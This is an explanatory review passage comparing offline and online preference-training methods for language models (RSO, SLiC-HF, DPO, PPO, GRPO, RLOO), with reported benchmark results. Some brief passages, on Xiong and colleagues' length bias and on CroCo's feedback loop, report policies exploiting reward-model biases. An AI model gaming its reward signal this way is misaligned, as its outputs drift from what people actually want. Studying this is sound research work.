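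The model's own samples account for 15.6 of the 17 points gained on dialogue, as judged by PaLM 2, and rejection sampling adds the other 1.4. RAFT's result also suggests that the model's own samples matter on dialogue. RAFT just fine-tunes on the best of those samples, and it scored 25.0%, about the same as DPO with human-labelled pairs. On summaries, rejection sampling contributed about two thirds of a much smaller gain.

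The human raters found a larger benefit from rejection sampling. On dialogue, they rated the average response 3.04 out of 5 for direct training, 3.21 for sample-rank and 3.37 for RSO, so using the model's own samples and then filtering them helped about equally. On summaries, they chose direct training twice as often as sample-rank. They did so with the hinge-norm loss too (21% for direct training, 11% for sample-rank and 46% for RSO), which makes chance a less likely explanation. So on summaries, switching to the model's own samples helped only once RSO had filtered them. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these ratings, which came from 47 people.

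Sample-rank differs from direct training in both who writes the responses and how they are labelled. *DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes a good preference pair, sorts datasets by both. Sample-rank also produces more data. For summaries, there were 93,000 human-labelled pairs, whereas sample-rank's four pairs for each of 117,000 posts come to 468,000. Some of the gain on dialogue may therefore come from the ranking model's labels or from having more pairs. Comparing sample-rank with RSO is a cleaner test, because in both the SFT model writes the responses and the ranking model labels them.

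Even there, the benefit may not come from matching the optimal policy. Tianqi Liu and colleagues also tried skipping rejection sampling and running a knockout tournament among all 64 responses. Winners go on to further comparisons, so good responses appear in more of the training pairs. With PaLM 2 as the judge, this version scored 71.1%, against 71.9% for RSO. The LiPO paper reports intervals of about ±1.1 points for similar policies on the same task, so this difference is too small to mean much. A version that used all 64 responses but ran only the first round of the tournament scored 68.8%. RSO and the full tournament both favour high-scoring responses, although RSO needs only four pairs per prompt and the tournament needs 63.

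That fits what Pan and colleagues found about the quality of preferred responses. When they always used the worst response as the rejected one and chose better preferred responses, an 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always used the best response as the preferred one and varied the rejected one, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. In their analysis, drawing more candidates helps mainly because the best one is likely to be better.

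The RSO paper also reports that, with an 11-billion-parameter policy, RSO improved on DPO's dialogue win rate by a relative 33.1%, from 52.8% to 70.3%. Ordinary sample-rank had already reached 66.8%. On summaries, the larger policy scored 85.0% with direct training and 86.0% with RSO.

Sampling can also produce pairs for prompts nobody has labelled. Tianqi Liu and colleagues adapted a model trained on Reddit summaries to CNN and Daily Mail articles, without human summaries or preferences for those articles. Direct training could use only the Reddit pairs, and won 37.4% of comparisons. Sample-rank and RSO generated summaries of the articles and labelled them with the Reddit ranking model. They won 38.6% and 39.7%, respectively.

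### An argument against DPO as well as PPO

RSO drops PPO's value network and sampling during training, but it keeps an explicit model of human preferences. Although avoiding such a model was much of DPO's appeal, Tianqi Liu and colleagues argue that it was a mistake, because judging which of two responses is better is easier to learn than writing a good one. A ranking model can therefore learn more from the same human comparisons, and the language model can then learn from its labels on new responses.

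Without a ranking model, people have to label any new samples used for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had suggested sampling responses from the SFT model and having people label them but, as the RSO paper points out, their experiments used existing pairs from other policies.

RSO is therefore a criticism of purely offline DPO as well as an alternative to PPO. It is also more complex than DPO or SLiC-HF. For each prompt, RSO calls the ranking model 67 times, while SLiC-HF calls it seven times to run a tournament among eight responses, and direct training doesn't call it at all.

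The argument for RSO also weakens the case for a fixed dataset. If the best pairs come from the optimal policy, a policy with some preference training should be a better source than the SFT model. That is a reason to sample new responses as training progresses, as PPO does.

### Sampling in rounds

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) partly followed this reasoning in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, pointing out that RSO's acceptance rate can collapse. If the best response scores one reward point above a typical one, the rate is $e^{-1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$ that is 14%, or about nine of 64 candidates, which is just enough. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about one in 22,000, and no practical number of samples gives a good approximation of the optimal policy.

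Their solution, multi-step RSO, starts with a large $\beta$, whose optimal policy is close to the SFT model and easy to sample. Those samples become the candidates for a slightly smaller $\beta$, and the process repeats until $\beta$ reaches its target. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, using eleven steps raises the acceptance rate at each step to about 40%.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model with Anthropic's dialogue prompts, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The SFT model's average reward was 0.27, DPO's was 2.15, RSO's was 2.25 and multi-step RSO's was 2.59. When GPT-4 compared multi-step RSO with DPO on 100 prompts, multi-step RSO won 37, lost 24 and tied 39. On prompts from a different dataset, DPO's reward fell by 0.44 and multi-step RSO's by 0.18.

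Single-round RSO's lead over DPO is much smaller than the 17-point gain that Tianqi Liu and colleagues found on dialogue. The DPO baseline probably explains much of the difference. Its pairs came from a fine-tuned version of the same 3-billion-parameter model, so DPO was already training on responses much like the policy's own. The experiments also used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes sampling in a single round difficult.

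Xiong and colleagues classify multi-step RSO as offline because it needs no new human labels, but it generates new responses from partly trained policies and so lacks the fixed dataset that SLiC-HF and RSO rely on. They also tested a version of DPO that used the same total number of labels but reserved about two thirds of them for responses from newer policies. It reached 2.67, only slightly more than multi-step RSO. The LiPO paper describes this line of work as improving RSO through iterative optimisation.

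Repeating the process can also amplify a reward model's biases. In a larger test, Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, using best-of-eight sampling to find good responses. The model won 30.5% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with GPT-4, but 24.2% after a correction for length. They suspect their reward model favoured long answers.

### When a model's own samples help

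Later studies found that the benefit depends on the model and the data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?* (2025) reports that on-policy pairs were three times as effective as a static dataset for Llama-3, but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It attributes the difference to preference training having two stages. A model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and only later benefits most from high-quality ones. On this account, a model at the first stage can learn more from other models' responses than from its own.

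Pan and colleagues mixed small amounts of on-policy data into an existing dataset, using the policy's own samples as rejected responses. When the preferred responses were good, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4%. When they were poor, the score rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. With good preferred responses, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell by about two points.

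Developers still use both sample-rank and rejection sampling to build pairs for DPO. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses sample-rank to train a research agent without the cost of online reinforcement learning. The SFT model attempts each task several times, and *OffSeeker* pairs each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which yields about 21,000 pairs after filtering. *Ada-RS* (2026) cites RSO as a basis for its rejection sampling, which favours correct and efficient answers. In its DPO version, however, the student model trains on responses from a separate teacher model rather than on its own samples.

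## Tests against PPO and online training

In SLiC-HF's comparison with PPO, human raters chose between summaries from 770-million-parameter T5 models and summaries that OpenAI had released from its 6.7-billion-parameter models.

| T5 model | OpenAI model | Raters chose T5 | Average words (T5, OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 56% | 23.7, 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF, labels from a reward model | PPO | 56% | 38.4, 33.0 |
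| SLiC-HF, labels from a ranking model | PPO | 66% | 36.9, 33.0 |

Only the 66% result is statistically significant. T5 was at 56% before any preference training, and SLiC-HF with a reward model was also at 56% against PPO, which suggests that the two methods improved their starting models by similar amounts. It also means that the match with a model almost nine times T5's size is due in large part to T5 itself.

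The ranking model raised the figure to 66%, but its summaries were about 12% longer than PPO's, and raters often favour longer summaries. When Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, SLiC-HF and PPO did about equally well. SLiC-HF's labelling models also had 11 billion parameters, while OpenAI's had 6.7 billion, although their accuracy was similar. These results support the abstract's claim that SLiC-HF is competitive with one PPO model from 2020, but not the stronger claim that it outperforms RLHF.

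### PPO against DPO

Two 2024 studies compared models trained with PPO and DPO. The first, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu, Fu and colleagues, found that PPO did better on dialogue, safety and programming. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied.

The gap was much larger on safety. Starting from the same SFT model, PPO gave safe responses 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. The SFT model had learned from general instructions, so its responses looked little like those in the preference pairs. Fine-tuning it on safe responses from the preference data before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new responses and labels them with a reward model, reached 99.9% after four rounds, though its responses were still less helpful than PPO's.

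On competitive programming problems, Xu and colleagues rewarded code that passed a set of tests. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the CodeContests test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO. The DPO model wrote meaningless code, so its score looks more like the result of a failed training run than a fair measure of offline training.

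The same study supports Zhao and colleagues' complaint that PPO is hard to tune. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, the first version of PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages (how much better each action turned out than predicted) brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%.

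In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on five preference datasets and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. It was 2.9 points better at coding but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more, with DPO's average score ranging from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets.

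PPO can also learn from prompts that have no labelled responses. When Ivison and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from a maths benchmark's training set, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%. Sample-rank and RSO share the advantage of learning from unlabelled prompts.

In the main comparisons, DPO learned from existing preference pairs while PPO learned from its own responses, so these studies can't show how much of PPO's lead came from the algorithm and how much from the data.

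### The same loss, online and offline

Tianqi Liu, Yao Zhao and Misha Khalman, who co-wrote SLiC-HF and RSO, also helped test online versions of the offline losses. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a small PaLM 2 model write two responses to each prompt during training. A large PaLM 2 model picked the better one, and the small model immediately learned from the pair. Human raters then compared summaries of Reddit posts from the online and offline versions.

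| Loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| SLiC (hinge-norm) | 71% | 27% | 2% |

In a separate four-way comparison, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, and an RLHF model 6%. Online training therefore worked well without a value network or PPO's other components.

But the offline models learned from existing human labels, while the online models learned from labels by the largest version of PaLM 2. When Guo and colleagues replaced that version with a labeller the same size as the policy, online DPO won only 35.8% of its comparisons with offline DPO, as judged by Gemini Pro. It won 46.7% with a medium-sized labeller and 82.1% with the large one, so online training was an advantage in this test only when the labeller was good enough.

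Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) controlled for this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for people and used it to relabel existing pairs of responses. The offline policy learned directly from these labels. For the online policy, a smaller preference model learned from the same labels and then judged new responses. Both policies used the IPO loss, and neither had extra information about the simulated preferences.

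Online training still did better than offline training on four tasks covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best results were higher. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline policy but only one configuration for the online policy, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

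### Online training without a value network

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keep online generation but drop the value network. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and their rewards are used to estimate how good a typical response is. If four responses have rewards of 4, 2, 1 and 1, GRPO subtracts their average, 2, to get advantages of 2, 0, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely.

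RLOO instead compares each response with the average of the other three. The advantages become 2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33, which are 4/3 times the previous values. Original GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards and keeps PPO's clipping. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, which removes the value-network noise that SLiC-HF cites as a reason PPO may be unstable.

GRPO also uses less memory than PPO. By the count that gave $10p$ for PPO and $4p$ for SLiC-HF, GRPO needs $6p$ with a reward model and reference policy the same size as the policy, or $5p$ if a program checks the answers instead of a reward model. At $6p$, GRPO removes about two thirds of the extra memory PPO needs over SLiC-HF, but it still has to generate responses during training.

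Online training can be expensive. In Li's tests on school maths with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a version of GRPO cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods and scored slightly lower. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.8% for offline DPO. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own successes.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested how often a policy needs to generate new responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on maths problems, with a program checking the answers, and on user requests, with a reward model scoring the responses. In the offline version, the original model wrote all the responses before training. This is essentially sample-rank with the DPO loss, so the experiment tests the approach in Liu's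 papers more directly than a comparison with DPO on existing preference pairs would.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO, generator updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | not tested | not tested |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO, generator updated every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7% | 49.8% |
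| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval 2 results and GPT-4o judged the ArenaHard results. Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and AlpacaEval 2. Online DPO and GRPO were about equal on maths, and each did better on one of the other benchmarks. Using only old responses hurt the model, but there is little sign in these results that dropping explicit reinforcement learning did.

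The semi-online versions, which update the generator only periodically, also weaken the argument that online generation is too slow. A generator that changes every 100 steps can produce all the responses for those steps in parallel. On maths, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step. On user requests, updating every 10 steps achieved most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, but more frequent updates helped on ArenaHard.

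The offline result on user requests may be unusually weak. Lanchantin and colleagues ran 1,500 training steps on only 1,000 prompts, so the offline policy probably trained on the same responses many times, while the online policies kept generating new ones. More prompts might narrow the gap.

### Why online training does better

One explanation is that fixed datasets cover too few of the responses a policy might produce. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference policy produces the first two equally often and never produces the third, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. A policy that produces the third response 90% of the time can still minimize DPO's loss, because the loss depends only on the first two. PPO's KL penalty rules this out. Likelihood displacement is the same problem in real models, where every response has nonzero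 probability.

Tang and colleagues tested coverage by saving all the responses from an online run, shuffling them and training a new policy on them offline. The new policy saw the same responses, but on most tasks it did little better than one trained offline in the usual way. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the success of semi-online training. So it seems that coverage alone is not enough, and that it also matters how close the responses are to those the policy would currently write. The exception was general chat, where shuffled data worked almost as well as online training. With a different loss, which simply imitates the better response in each pair, shuffled data also worked about as well as online training.

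The offline policy barely improved on the SFT model when both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, even though these responses were better. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, probably because they resembled what the policy wrote at the start of training. Larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training but didn't close it.

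A second explanation is that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them, which was also RSO's argument for a separate ranking model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start by noting that a reward model learns from the same human comparisons as offline DPO, so its labels can't contain new information about what people prefer. They prove that online and offline training lead to the same policy if the policy and reward model can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

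Swamy and colleagues' online version of DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points on Reddit summaries, using the same human data, loss and settings. They argue that limited data is enough for the reward model to learn a fairly simple rule for judging summaries, so online training only has to search among policies that do well by that rule, while offline DPO searches among all policies.

They tested this by making judging and writing about equally hard. For two-word summaries, further online training improved an offline DPO policy's win rate by about one point at most. When the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, online training brought no improvement. Both results fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. And a reward model can't easily predict overlap with a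 summary it hasn't seen, so its labels may have been poor.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also suggests that a separate preference model explains part of the gap, and considers whether offline training could use that model's knowledge without new responses.

The best defence of the offline approach is that much of the evidence against offline DPO supports using a ranking model to label the policy's own responses, as SLiC-HF and RSO do. In the "online" method that Swamy and colleagues describe, the policy generates 25 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and worst, and the policy trains on those pairs. A single round starting from the SFT model is almost the same as sample-rank, which Zhao and colleagues call offline.

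*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, even finds offline training better. With the same reward model labelling the responses, offline DPO improved by about 0.6 points within 200 steps, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps adapting to the reward model's biases. Offline training limits this because the policy can't find new responses that exploit those biases. This can't be true of every separate reward model, though, since Lanchantin and colleagues also used one and online training did much better. Which method does better probably depends on the quality of the reward model and how easily the policy can exploit it.

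### What developers use

Most leading developers have kept online training. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that training the most capable models almost always involved a reward model followed by online reinforcement learning. They also note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, were trained with on-policy reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute GRPO's popularity to the success of such reasoning models. RLOO is also still used, for example in all the reinforcement learning experiments in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026).

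Offline methods have had more influence on open models and smaller projects. Ivison and colleagues list Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct and Tülu 2 among the strong models trained with DPO, and according to the RLHF Book, DPO's greatest contribution is making preference training easier to try. Cost is still a reason to choose DPO for agents such as *OffSeeker*, whose attempts at a task can be long and expensive to generate.
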